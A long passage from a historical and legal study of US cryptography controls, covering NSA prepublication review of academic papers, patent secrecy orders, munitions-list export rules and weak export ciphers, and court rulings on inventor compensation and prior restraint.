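Inman had become director in July 1977, within days of Meyer's letter. That autumn and winter he had two groups study what to do about public cryptography. According to Johnson, a committee of senior NSA staff told him he could do nothing, ask Congress for new powers, or seek voluntary cooperation. The codebreakers of the agency's G Group argued for doing nothing because they feared that any public debate would alert foreign governments to the weakness of their ciphers and lead them to buy better ones.

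Inman first tried legislation, and Silver drafted a bill for a Cryptologic Board that could restrict sensitive material for up to five years, with prison for those who disobeyed. The bill never became law. Meanwhile, President Carter had divided responsibility for cryptography, leaving military and diplomatic protection with the NSA and giving the Commerce Department a role in protecting commercial data. Commerce wanted to help companies sell and use encryption.

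Inman thought he would have to persuade scientists whether or not he got a law. He visited the University of California at Berkeley, where he and the faculty talked past one another for an hour. Then the vice-chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth and national security really was at risk. The discussion became more productive, and the faculty suggested finding an intermediary whom both sides trusted. Richard Atkinson, the NSF's director, proposed the American Council on Education, an association of universities.

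In October 1978, when the government released the Phasorphone from its secrecy order, Inman gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by one. He said the government should restrict only the most difficult cases, and the two sides should discuss where the limits lay. But he had not given up on compulsion, and in the interview he suggested the Atomic Energy Act, with its rule on Restricted Data, as a model for cryptography. Silver later told academics that they could probably get better terms from the NSA than from Congress.

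Congress was also investigating. The published hearings of the House Committee on Government Operations record that Preyer's subcommittee heard from Davida, Inman and the historian David Kahn on 20 March 1980. The committee's report that year, which has the same title as the hearings, is the one that described the patent office as waiting table for the defence agencies. Inman disliked the draft and complained to Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee. Boland asked the report's sponsors to consult his committee before taking up such matters again. The sponsors still published their criticism, but Inman had gained an ally in Congress, and the Act kept its basic design.

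### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by their professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. Heyman co-chaired the group. At a preliminary meeting in May 1979, Davida had been the only cryptography researcher from outside the government. Hellman later took part in the group's decision.

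None of the members sought a security clearance for this work, so the NSA could not show them the secrets it wanted to protect. They accepted as a working assumption that some restraint was needed. They considered requiring authors to submit every cryptography paper to the NSA, but rejected the idea partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

Their compromise became more voluntary as they worked on it. Reason describes a version that every member except Davida approved in October 1980. It invited authors to submit papers but let the NSA ask a court to stop publication or to make an author hand over a paper he had not submitted. Wallerstein's description of the final recommendation mentions no such powers and says that neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply. Reason went to press too early to report the change, which may explain its much more alarmed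 tone.

Under the final scheme, an author would send a manuscript to the NSA when submitting it to a journal. The NSA would return it promptly with any requests for changes, deletions or delay, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could seek advice from a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, and could then publish anyway. Because authors could ignore the NSA's requests, this was voluntary prepublication review rather than a government ban, though Johnson calls it a procedure for "prior restraint".

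Davida wrote a minority report against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory and that the NSA would cite the group's report as expert support for controls. Another objection was that delaying publication would give officials more time to issue a secrecy order. This objection was strong against the October version but weaker against the final one, which let authors publish without waiting.

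Hellman, whose work had led to Meyer's letter, voted for the scheme. Inman had talked to him privately, and Johnson writes that Hellman and others came to believe the NSA had a legitimate interest in their work.

By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under these procedures. It thought two had national security implications, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction, according to Wallerstein. Johnson reports that reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. The numbers are small, but they show that researchers could tell the NSA about their work before publication and nearly always publish it as written.

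However, the authors who took part were probably those who expected the least trouble, since anyone who thought the NSA would object could stay out. Wallerstein estimates that the whole field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so participation was substantial, but some of the 46 may have come from places such as MIT that would have sent their papers anyway.

The NSA disliked the precedent of a purely voluntary system and worried that a journal could publish a paper while the agency's reviewers were still reading it. Its greatest fear was a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that the system would fail to stop. This fear was reasonable because a scheme can work well for ordinary papers and still fail on the one that matters most. A researcher with such a result would also have the most to lose by delaying publication.

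The group had proposed its scheme as a trial, and it gradually lost importance, most likely because the field outgrew it. In 1982 the field consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and the NSA expected many more to arrive as companies became interested. Newcomers had not been part of the original agreement, and foreigners had little reason to follow it. Authors also faced no penalty for ignoring the scheme and gained little from following it beyond good relations with the NSA. Wallerstein warned against copying it in other fields, because few government agencies knew their subject as well as the NSA knew cryptography.

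### The 1987 order on an identification scheme

Amos Fiat, Uriel Feige and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, devised a way for a person to prove that she knows a secret without revealing anything about it, called a zero-knowledge proof. A bank card could use one to show that it is genuine without giving the shop's terminal anything a thief could copy, and a military radio could use one to identify itself as friendly.

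A toy version again uses a product of two primes, this time 7 × 11 = 77. Alice's secret is 10. She squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and publishes the remainder, 23. With large primes, nobody could work back from the published number to the secret.

To identify herself, Alice picks a random number, say 13, and sends the remainder of its square, 169, which is 15. The checker then tosses a coin. On heads, he asks for the random number and confirms that its square leaves 15. On tails, he asks for the random number multiplied by the secret, and Alice sends the remainder of 130, which is 53. The checker squares 53 and gets a remainder of 37, the same as he gets from 15 times 23.

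An impostor can prepare a good answer to either question but not to both, so she has an even chance of getting through one round. Her chance of getting through 20 is less than one in a million. The checker learns nothing about the secret, because each answer he sees is either a random number or the secret masked by a random number.

The inventors applied for an American patent, and in 1987 the patent office put the application under a secrecy order. Susan Landau recounted in 1988 that the inventors were foreigners who had already presented the work, and that the government quickly withdrew the order. The Act's penalties could do little to suppress an idea that was already known outside the country where it was invented and had never been an American secret.

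The NSA seems to have helped the inventors this time. Johnson writes that the agency helped lift an order on one of Shamir's applications and that Shamir thanked it. Johnson does not give a date or describe the invention, but his account fits this case. Another agency had presumably asked for the order. The NSA was well placed to see that the order was pointless, because it had spent years learning what academics published and how they reacted to threats.

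### What ended the restrictions

| Researchers | Government pressure | Main help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symposium speakers, 1977 | Unofficial warning from an NSA employee | Universities and the IEEE | Papers presented |
| Davida, 1978 | Secrecy order | University administration | Lifted in about two months |
| Nicolai and partners, 1978 | Secrecy order | Press and a senator | Lifted in about six months |
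| Adleman and Rivest, 1980–81 | NSA objection to NSF grants | NSF and MIT | Grants made, with a duty to report |
| Fiat, Feige and Shamir, 1987 | Secrecy order | Earlier presentations and probably the NSA | Lifted quickly |

Prior publication seems to have been decisive in 1987, but it did not prevent the secrecy order on the Phasorphone. Rosenblum told his colleagues in April 1978 that the techniques were already public, and Inman imposed the order anyway. The techniques were as public in April as they were when the order was reversed in October, but by then *Science*, the Associated Press and a senator had taken notice. Their attention explains the reversal better than a fresh technical assessment does. Inman's wish for better relations with scientists may also have helped.

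Institutional backing probably made the process faster. Both orders came in the same month, but Davida's university got his lifted about four months before the Seattle inventors were free of theirs. These are only two cases, and the devices were different. Neither order ended through the appeal that Congress had provided, though an inventor with no chancellor or journalist to call would have had to rely on it.

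Inman later regretted some of his worry about academic research. *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes his remark in Stanford's alumni magazine that he would have been more interested in how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. By then American businesses needed strong encryption against foreign eavesdroppers and thieves, and a government that had delayed public-key cryptography for ten years would have denied them that protection too.

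These cases give too hopeful a picture of what happened to inventors in general. A writer for Reason estimated that the patent office placed about 44 privately funded inventions under secrecy orders in 1978. The Phasorphone was one of them. Davida's device, another well-known case from that year, was federally funded. Publicity helped end orders, and inventors who got none left little trace, so the cases historians can study are probably ones in which control was unusually short. Nicolai and his partners took a risk by talking to reporters while their order was in force, whereas a more cautious inventor would have kept quiet and waited for the renewal notice.

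## Cryptography on the munitions list and after

The Seattle inventors needed a licence to export Cryptext, their pocket encryption device, because the government had put encryption on the US Munitions List, its catalogue of weapons under export control. University researchers had largely won the freedom to publish ciphers by the early 1980s, but companies that built products from those ciphers had to negotiate with the government for nearly twenty more years.

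Many entries on the list described things that only an army would buy, or were explicitly limited to military use. The federal judge Charles Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, quoted the entries for tanks, half-tracks and gun carriers, and for body armour designed or modified for military use. The entry for cryptography had no such limit. It covered systems and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", which included a word processor that could lock a file with a password. This breadth mattered little while soldiers, diplomats and spies were the main users of good ciphers, but by the 1980s ordinary businesses wanted them too.

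Most dual-use goods are on a different list, run by the Commerce Department. According to a 1996 National Academies report on cryptography policy, the State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence, could refuse one on grounds as general as the national interest, and did not have to consider whether a foreign firm sold the same product. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, could refuse only on narrow grounds, and had to take foreign supply into account. Exporters could ship many items on its list without prior approval.

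A firm that was unsure which list covered its product could ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling. The department consulted Commerce and Defense before ruling, and on cryptography it relied heavily on the NSA. Firms hoped for the Commerce list, because the government would then review their product only once. By 1990 the government had moved products that only check a user's identity or detect tampering to the Commerce list. Software for bank transactions could use ciphers of any strength. Strong general-purpose encryption stayed on the munitions list.

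### Showing the design to the NSA

To get a licence or a favourable ruling, a firm had to explain its product to a government whose cipher experts also broke codes. The National Academies committee concluded that the purpose of the controls was both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to provide "a tool for monitoring and influencing the commercial development of cryptography". American firms were more likely than foreign ones to show officials their source code, and the committee worried that the government would know much less about the world's encryption products if foreign firms took over the market.

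The NSA encouraged firms to discuss products with it while engineers were still designing them, and offered to sign agreements protecting the firms' trade secrets. It would not promise a licence in return, because the strength of a cipher depends on how programmers finally implement it. A firm could therefore reveal its plans, change them at the agency's request, and still not get a licence.

Official figures left out most of this bargaining. Officials told the committee they approved nearly all applications, usually within a few weeks. Vendors said they did not apply when the NSA had told them in preliminary talks that a product would fail, and that negotiating changes took far longer than the formal decision.

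Several firms spoke to the committee only in confidence because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next application. A very small number said they were fairly comfortable with the system. The public record probably makes relations between the agency and industry look better than they were.

The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law set no limit on its strength. Netscape sold a web browser with strong encryption in American shops, but the free version online had weak encryption because foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the free version. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what people could buy in the United States, knowing that most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product.

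The control applied whether or not a firm disclosed its design, but disclosure gave the NSA a chance to influence the design before it was finished, as the agency had done with IBM. A firm could avoid talks with the agency by selling only to Americans, but according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992), American firms in the industry made more than half of their sales to foreign customers.

### A book and a disk

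In 1994 an engineer named Philip Karn tested how far the munitions list reached. On 12 February he asked the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction ruling on *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code of several ciphers in its fifth part. The department replied on 2 March that the munitions rules did not apply to the book, but that this answer did not cover the disks that readers could order from the author. On 9 March Karn asked about a disk containing the code from part five, and the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article".

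Karn appealed within the department, but the U.S. Department of State (1994) reaffirmed its ruling by letter on 7 October and rejected a second appeal the following June. Karn sued in September 1995 and lost on 22 March 1996, two years after asking about the disk.

The rules exempted "technical data" that was already public, but the department said the exemption did not cover cryptographic software. The department treated the disk as software because a computer could read it directly. Someone with only the book had to type in the code or scan the pages, which Karn conceded took more time and effort.

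Richey refused to review whether the disk belonged on the munitions list, because he read the statute as barring courts from doing so. In considering Karn's claim that the ruling violated his freedom of speech, he assumed for the sake of argument that source code was speech. He then held that the government was restricting the disk because it would help foreigners encrypt their messages, not because of any idea it expressed. Under American law, such a restriction is easier to justify than a ban on ideas, but it must serve an important government interest and be no broader than that interest requires.

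As evidence of the government's interest, Richey accepted a statement by William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign targets to keep vital information from the United States. Karn objected that the same ciphers were already available abroad, or were so weak that the NSA could break them. Richey regarded this objection as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy and would not examine it, so the court never tested whether controlling the disk did any good.

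Cryptographers ridiculed the distinction. The National Academies committee recorded one comment, "They think that terrorists can't type?", but it also found some logic in the government's position. A policy of denial relies on many small barriers, and an adversary can make mistakes when typing. Releasing the disk would also have made it harder to refuse the next firm that wanted to export source code. But this barrier was very low, since only one person had to type the code correctly and everyone else could copy the file.

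Karn turned a doubtful case into a formal refusal by asking. The restriction would have applied to the disk even if he had not asked, and after his first request he had received written confirmation that he could export the book. He applied again when the Commerce Department took over encryption licensing at the end of 1996. James Lewis, an official there, classified the disk as a controlled item under the new rules.

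### Fast approval for a weaker product

Most software firms did not want a test case, and many would accept a weaker cipher to get a quick answer. In the early 1990s Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. The NSA then agreed to a compromise, which the Bush administration concluded with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, on 17 July 1992. A mass-market program could move quickly to the Commerce list if it used RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security, with a 40-bit key. Industry officials could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for further concessions, according to Reason.

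The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, without a formal procedure for public comment. A program could not encrypt the same data with both ciphers, or let users alter the cipher or lengthen the key. If it used public-key cryptography to deliver the 40-bit key, the public key could have at most 512 bits, or about 155 digits. Fifteen years earlier, the inventors of RSA had recommended about 200 digits or more, so the exportable version was weaker than what they had recommended.

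The firm then took a "vector test". The State Department sent it test data and a random key, the firm encrypted the data with its program, and the department checked the result against the known answer. An exact match qualified the program for the Commerce list.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and its weakness was obvious from the start. In *NSA allows encryption*, Garfinkel reported an estimate that one fast computer would need a year to break a message. An executive at the computer maker NeXT told him that a few hundred of his company's machines could do it in a day. In the summer of 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found a 40-bit RC4 key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

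On 28 January 1997 RSA Data Security invited the public to find keys of various lengths for RC5, a newer cipher. That day Goldberg (1997), a graduate student at Berkeley, announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* that he had found the 40-bit key in just under three and a half hours. He had used about 250 idle machines, which together tried 100 billion keys an hour. The decoded message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." Bill Stewart calculated on the same mailing list that Goldberg had tried only about 350 billion keys, so he was slightly lucky. According to Richard Clayton, a group organised from Zurich found the same key a few minutes later.

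The table compares how long Goldberg's machines would have needed to try every key with how long volunteers took to find each RC5 key. The dates for the longer keys come from *Swiss-based Ph.D. Student Solves 48-bit Key in RSA Data* (Farber, 1997) and *Project RC5*, a volunteer group's account of its searches.

| Key length | Possible keys | Full search on Goldberg's machines | Time to find the RC5 key |
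|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 11 hours | 3.5 hours (January 1997) |
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 117 days | 13 days (February 1997) |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 82 years | 250 days (October 1997) |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 21,000 years | 1,757 days (July 2002) |

A government could search the keys of a 40-bit cipher much faster than a student could with borrowed workstations. A machine as fast as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's 1998 DES cracker, but built for a 40-bit cipher, would try every key in about 12 seconds.

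The National Academies committee could find no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits, which it thought was most likely a political compromise. The arrangement gave firms access to foreign markets, but it gave their customers very little protection against anyone with a roomful of computers. Lotus, a software company, found another way to satisfy the government. Computer Business Review reported that its Domino program kept a 56-bit key, but Lotus let the American government have 16 of the bits. The government then had 40 bits left to search, which is 65,536 times less work than anyone else faced. (The magazine wrongly called this a reduction of 16 orders of magnitude.)

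### From the Clipper chip to the rules of January 2000

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared a mass market in telephones that the police could not tap, and on 16 April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Each chip had its own built-in key. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key, an arrangement called key escrow, so that investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to calls. Nearly all the written comments opposed the plan, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994, according to the National Academies history of the policy. AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few private customers wanted it, and foreign buyers had even less reason to choose a product whose keys the American government held.

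Phil Zimmermann wrote a free email encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). He said that people should not use it outside the United States, but somebody else posted it to an Internet discussion group and foreigners copied it. In 1993 it emerged that he was the target of a federal criminal investigation into possible violations of export law. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. The National Academies committee thought that officials were really worried about the number of users, since two copies of a good program abroad pose no threat but 20 million might.

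Unlike the firms that negotiated with the NSA, Zimmermann had not asked for permission. He was under investigation for about three years, and his program became one of the most widely used for secure email. Software companies could hardly do the same, because they had shareholders, foreign offices and future licence applications to protect.

The committee's report, published in the spring of 1996, recommended that the government relax export controls gradually without abolishing them, and allow easy export of products using 56-bit DES. In November, President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce list by executive order, and the Commerce Department's rules took effect on 30 December. The rules let firms export 56-bit products if the firms promised to build or market systems from which authorised people could recover the keys. The order also set aside the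 usual duty to consider whether similar products were available abroad, so firms lost one of the main advantages of having their products on the Commerce list.

After that, the government eased the rules almost every year. In June 1997 it let Netscape and Microsoft sell 128-bit software to banks for financial transactions, according to O'Reilly's *Political Aspects of Cryptography*. In 1998 it dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. Firms could then export these products to all but seven countries after a single technical review, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. In December 1998 the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on military and dual-use exports, agreed on a common limit of 64 bits for mass-market products. EE Times' *Vienna agreement loosens some exports* reported scorn from opponents of control.

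The largest change came in September 1999, when the administration announced that firms could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review. The policy excluded only countries the government regarded as supporters of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. The Commerce Department issued the rules on 14 January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw them as a victory. Firms still needed a licence to sell many products to foreign governments. In July 2000 the administration removed the licence requirement for exports to the European Union and several other allies.

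### What the controls achieved

Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages for as long as possible. Their senior officials told the National Academies committee that they expected encryption to reduce what they could collect in the long run and were trying to delay that. The committee judged that the controls had significantly slowed the use of cryptography worldwide.

The committee had three reasons. The controls had clearly limited foreign sales of American encryption products. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, so buyers could not easily go elsewhere. Few foreign firms offered general-purpose software with encryption built in, and a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, published in January 1996, found no such foreign software. The FBI also told the committee that the controls may well have slowed the spread of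 encryption within the United States.

This evidence shows the controls' effect on sales more clearly than their effect on the NSA's most important targets. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and American export law could not stop them. Few Americans used encryption, although they could legally buy any cipher they liked, which suggests that many foreigners would not have used it even without the controls. The committee thought that the controls and a general indifference to security both contributed to the low use of encryption.

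Nobody outside the government can measure the main benefit, because the value of the messages agencies read remains secret. The cost to industry was nearly as uncertain. Trade groups' figures ranged from $160 million in known losses in 1993 to as much as $60 billion a year in computer sales at risk by 2000. The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a plausible minimum.

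### Why the government gave way

Foreign supply weakened the case for control, though more slowly than the industry claimed. By March 1996 the company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide. It had obtained fewer than a tenth of them, and the committee found serious flaws in several foreign products just by reading their manuals. One British product accepted a one-character key. But the committee had no reason to believe that comparable American products were better, and foreign firms could improve. Digital Data Security Limited, which sells an encryption toolkit, points out that Western countries' Cold War export agreement had already exempted mass-market and public-domain software. American firms therefore faced restrictions that some of their competitors did not.

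Commercial pressure best explains the timing of the concessions. The 1992 agreement followed Levine's bill, and later concessions came as businesses began trading over the Internet. Encryption had been a specialised product for banks, but now almost every software company needed it. In 1999 senators held a hearing on the PROTECT bill, which would allow firms to export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available (U.S. Senate). The administration could see that Congress might decide the matter itself.

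Lawsuits probably mattered most at the end. Karn lost, but Daniel Bernstein won in a federal appeals court in May 1999, four months before the administration announced its new policy, and Peter Junger had a similar case pending. The government had already relaxed the rules in 1992, 1996 and 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against it, so lawsuits cannot explain all of the loosening. They may help explain why the 2000 rules were so lenient on published source code.

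The government did not restore the old export limits after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as the title of Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* suggests. In June 2002 it relaxed the rules again, letting firms export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

### What exporters must still report

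Encryption remains under export control today, but most exporters rely on License Exception ENC, a standing permission in section 740.17 of the Commerce Department's export regulations. The duties depend on how sensitive the product is:

- A firm selling an ordinary business product can classify it without asking anyone and ship it at once, but must send in a list of such products by 1 February each year. Since a rule change in 2021, makers of most mass-market products do not even have to do that.
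- For more sensitive items, such as network infrastructure, unpublished source code or unusual ciphers, the firm must file a classification request describing the design. It can usually ship to private customers 30 days later, not counting any days on which officials have put the request on hold.
- For some of these sensitive items, the firm must also report its exports twice a year.

The exception does not cover embargoed countries, and firms still need licences to sell the most sensitive products to many foreign governments. Learn Export Compliance's undated *Guide to New US Encryption Export Regulations* describes what appears to be an earlier, stricter version, in which firms had to notify both BIS and the NSA even about products with keys of 64 bits or less.

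The annual product lists still go to the NSA as well as to BIS, so the government has kept much of the information it used to get from licensing, while giving up most of its power to refuse exports. The 30-day limit also means that it can no longer delay a product simply by not answering, as the State Department once could. Today a programmer could post the code from Karn's disk on a website without notifying anyone, because the ciphers are standard.

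### Export ciphers in 2015

In the 1990s, export rules made American firms write weak ciphers for the foreign versions of their software. When a browser connects to a secure website, the two computers first agree on a cipher that both support, so firms also included these export-grade ciphers in their stronger versions to let them communicate with the weaker ones. After 2000 firms no longer needed the export-grade ciphers, but many kept them to support old software.

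In March 2015 researchers from the French institute INRIA, Microsoft and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the connection, such as a public wireless network, altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A website that still supported it replied with a 512-bit RSA key, the maximum that the 1992 conditions had allowed. Because of a programming error, many browsers accepted this key, which they had not requested. The attacker could then work out its two primes in a few hours, using about $100 of rented computing time. Many servers used the same key for days or longer, so the attacker could reuse the result. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's public website.

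Two months later, researchers disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. It exploited a flaw in the connection procedure, so it worked even on browsers without programming errors. After a week of calculation on a 512-bit prime, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Most of the vulnerable websites shared a single prime, so one week's work was enough to attack most of them. About 8 per cent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

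Software makers share the blame because they had fifteen years to remove the old ciphers. But they had added those ciphers only to satisfy the export rules, and by 2015 the people at risk included the Americans whose communications the NSA was supposed to protect.

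## What courts have decided about secrecy, speech and compensation

Few of the inventors described so far took the government to court. Davida's university and the Seattle inventors got their secrecy orders lifted by protesting, and IBM negotiated. Those who did sue wanted either compensation for their losses from secrecy or the right to publish. Judges have awarded very little money under the 1951 Act. They have done more to protect publication, but in cases about newspapers and computer code, never for an inventor under a secrecy order.

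### What an inventor has to prove

The U.S. Code allows an inventor to seek compensation for the government's use of his invention "resulting from his disclosure". Read literally, that phrase could defeat many claims. If a defence contractor's own engineers thought of the same idea, the contractor's use of it did not result from the inventor's application.

The leading case is *Halpern v. United States* (1958), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In 1941 Otto Halpern discovered a way for an object to escape detection by radar. The Navy let its lawyers tell the judges nothing more about the discovery. Halpern voluntarily took the idea to the government's wartime research office, which sent him to the Radiation Laboratory at MIT. The laboratory hired him under a contract that let him keep ownership of the original discovery. He worked on it for four years without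 a secrecy order. He applied for a patent in March 1945 and received a secrecy order on 3 May.

The secrecy order on Halpern's invention was still in force thirteen years later. The patent office had told him in 1951 that fourteen of his claims were allowable, but the defence departments refused to pay him, and he sued. The government replied that he could not sue until the order ended, that the Act did not authorise a secret trial, and that the case was barred anyway by the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

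The Second Circuit rejected all three arguments. The judges would not assume that Congress had created rights "existing only at the mercy of government officials". A trial could be closed to the public if that posed no serious risk to the secret, and the Navy's own stenographers, who already typed letters about the invention, could record the testimony. The government could not use the privilege to stop a case tried this way. Halpern's position was stronger because he already knew the secret and was not asking to see anybody else's. The ruling awarded him no money but gave him the chance of a trial, which the trial judge could still refuse as too risky.

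Honeywell had more resources but did no better under the Act. In 1985 an engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell applied for a patent on night-vision goggles that worked alongside a full-colour display. The Navy had the application placed under a secrecy order from April 1986 to September 2000. An examiner approved its claims in 1987 but withdrew that approval after the order ended, because the inventor had another patent on much the same idea. Honeywell replaced the claims with some from a related application and obtained a patent in 2002.

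In *Honeywell International, et al v. USA* (2008), Judge Susan Braden of the Court of Federal Claims held that Honeywell was not entitled to compensation because the claims in its patent were not the ones the Navy had sealed. An appeals court reversed her in 2010. The court told her to decide whether the Invention Secrecy Act requires that the inventor's disclosure led to the government's use, and whether Honeywell's disclosure had done so, according to the law firm Finnegan's digest *Last Month at the Federal Circuit* (2010). Honeywell ultimately won $1.9 million for ordinary patent infringement and nothing under the Act, according to *Honeywell Wins $1.9M Award In Night Vision Patent Suit* (Flaherty, 2012).

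Other claims failed for lack of evidence or on procedural grounds. The Court of Federal Claims noted in its survey of earlier cases that an inventor named Weiss, who had twice been under a secrecy order, lost because he could not show that anyone had tried to license an invention he had been forbidden to describe.

Alton Hornback, who had invented a sensor, asked the Air Force for compensation in August 1987, the same month his secrecy order arrived. The Air Force refused in 1988 (Federal Circuit, 1994). A later suit failed in 1998 because he had not first completed the agency's own claims procedure. He lost again in April 2010, when the court held that the Act does not cover government use after a patent has issued (Finnegan, 2010).

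Eugene Clift sued in January 1976, alleging that the government had used his cryptographic device. In 1991, in *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Burns was still deciding whether the case could go on. Clift was in a worse position than Halpern because he needed to know what was inside the government's cipher machines to prove use. Nestor thinks the state secrets privilege will usually succeed when a claimant needs classified information he does not already have.

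The inventor with the largest known award was Farrand Optical, a manufacturer. At the government's request, Farrand had shared its engineering information on gun sights with a second company, and in 1955 it sued over the sights that the Air Force had then bought from that company. Dignan, in *Patents*, reports a judgment of more than $650,000, which an appeals panel reversed in 1962 because it thought Farrand had sued in the wrong court. Judge Moore later recorded that the full court had split equally, which preserved Farrand's right to sue in the court it had chosen. Whatever Farrand finally received, it could base its claim on sights the government had bought, whereas Weiss had to estimate sales that never happened.

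### The settlement of 2015

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, of Michigan, invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. They intended it for both airliners and military planes, so they stood to lose civilian customers. In *Complaint and Jury Demand* (Damnjanovic and Damnjanovic, 2014), they sought compensation for two secrecy orders, dated January 2009 and November 2013, that the Air Force had requested. They also argued that the Act violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech.

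The judge dismissed the free-speech claim in September 2015 but let part of the case continue. The government settled that December, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Entering Judgment* (2015) set the payment at $63,000. That is about $9,000 for each year between the first order and the settlement, before any lawyers' fees. FA Magazine described the settlement as a rare instance of the government paying private inventors for a secret application, and noted that it ended a suit that might have threatened the law.

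In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations called the right to compensation "more illusory than real". In 1958 the Second Circuit had used a word close to "illusory" for the result it was trying to avoid. The committee's verdict still seems fair for private inventors, who could not sensibly count on compensation when deciding whether to file. The court record probably understates how often they are paid, though, because agencies can settle claims without a lawsuit, and such payments would leave few public traces.

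### Bans on publication

A secrecy order forbids speech before it happens, which makes it a prior restraint. American judges distrust prior restraints more than punishment after publication. In 1931 the Supreme Court said a government might keep some information out of print in wartime, such as the sailing dates of troopships, but it treated preventing prior restraints as the main purpose of press freedom.

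The best-known case began in June 1971, when the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* started publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government asked the courts to stop them and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. The test usually drawn from the case is that courts may block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this test to AI. The test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, one of nine that the justices wrote separately. Some justices also stressed that Congress had passed no law allowing an injunction in such a case.

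The standard for a secrecy order is far lower, since an agency's opinion is enough and no judge has to agree. Nestor asks how the government could justify silencing a private inventor when it could not stop newspapers from printing its own classified papers, though she accepts that some orders would meet even a strict test. Her comparison is strong but not conclusive. The newspapers were contributing to a debate about a war, while an inventor usually wants to sell something. The inventor also chose to file a patent application, and Congress has expressly authorised secrecy orders, which it had not done for the 1971 injunctions.

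### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 a judge relied on a statute to ban an article. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland and his editors wanted to show that secrecy kept the public out of debates about nuclear weapons without protecting anyone.

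The magazine had sent a draft of the article to outside readers, and a copy reached George Rathjens, an MIT professor, who passed it to the Department of Energy. The editors then sent the article to the department themselves and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, the "born secret" category of the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite them, but the editors refused.

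The government sued in Wisconsin, where Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March and an injunction on 26 March. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb would still take an industrial effort that few countries could afford. But he thought it might help such a country build one sooner, and he feared that a mistaken ruling could end in nuclear war. He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical and because Congress had provided for injunctions this time.

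Over the following months, parts of the secret became public. A researcher working for the defence found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the government designs nuclear weapons. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the bomb as a hobby, set out his own version of the secret in a letter to a senator, and a small Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

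An appeals court had heard arguments only days before the case collapsed, and it never ruled. The born-secret rule therefore remained in force, with one trial judge's temporary injunction in its favour. Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court directly addressed the rule. Both sides had reasons to let the case end, since the magazine could now publish and the government avoided the risk that an appeals court would strike down a rule it used every day to discourage disclosure.

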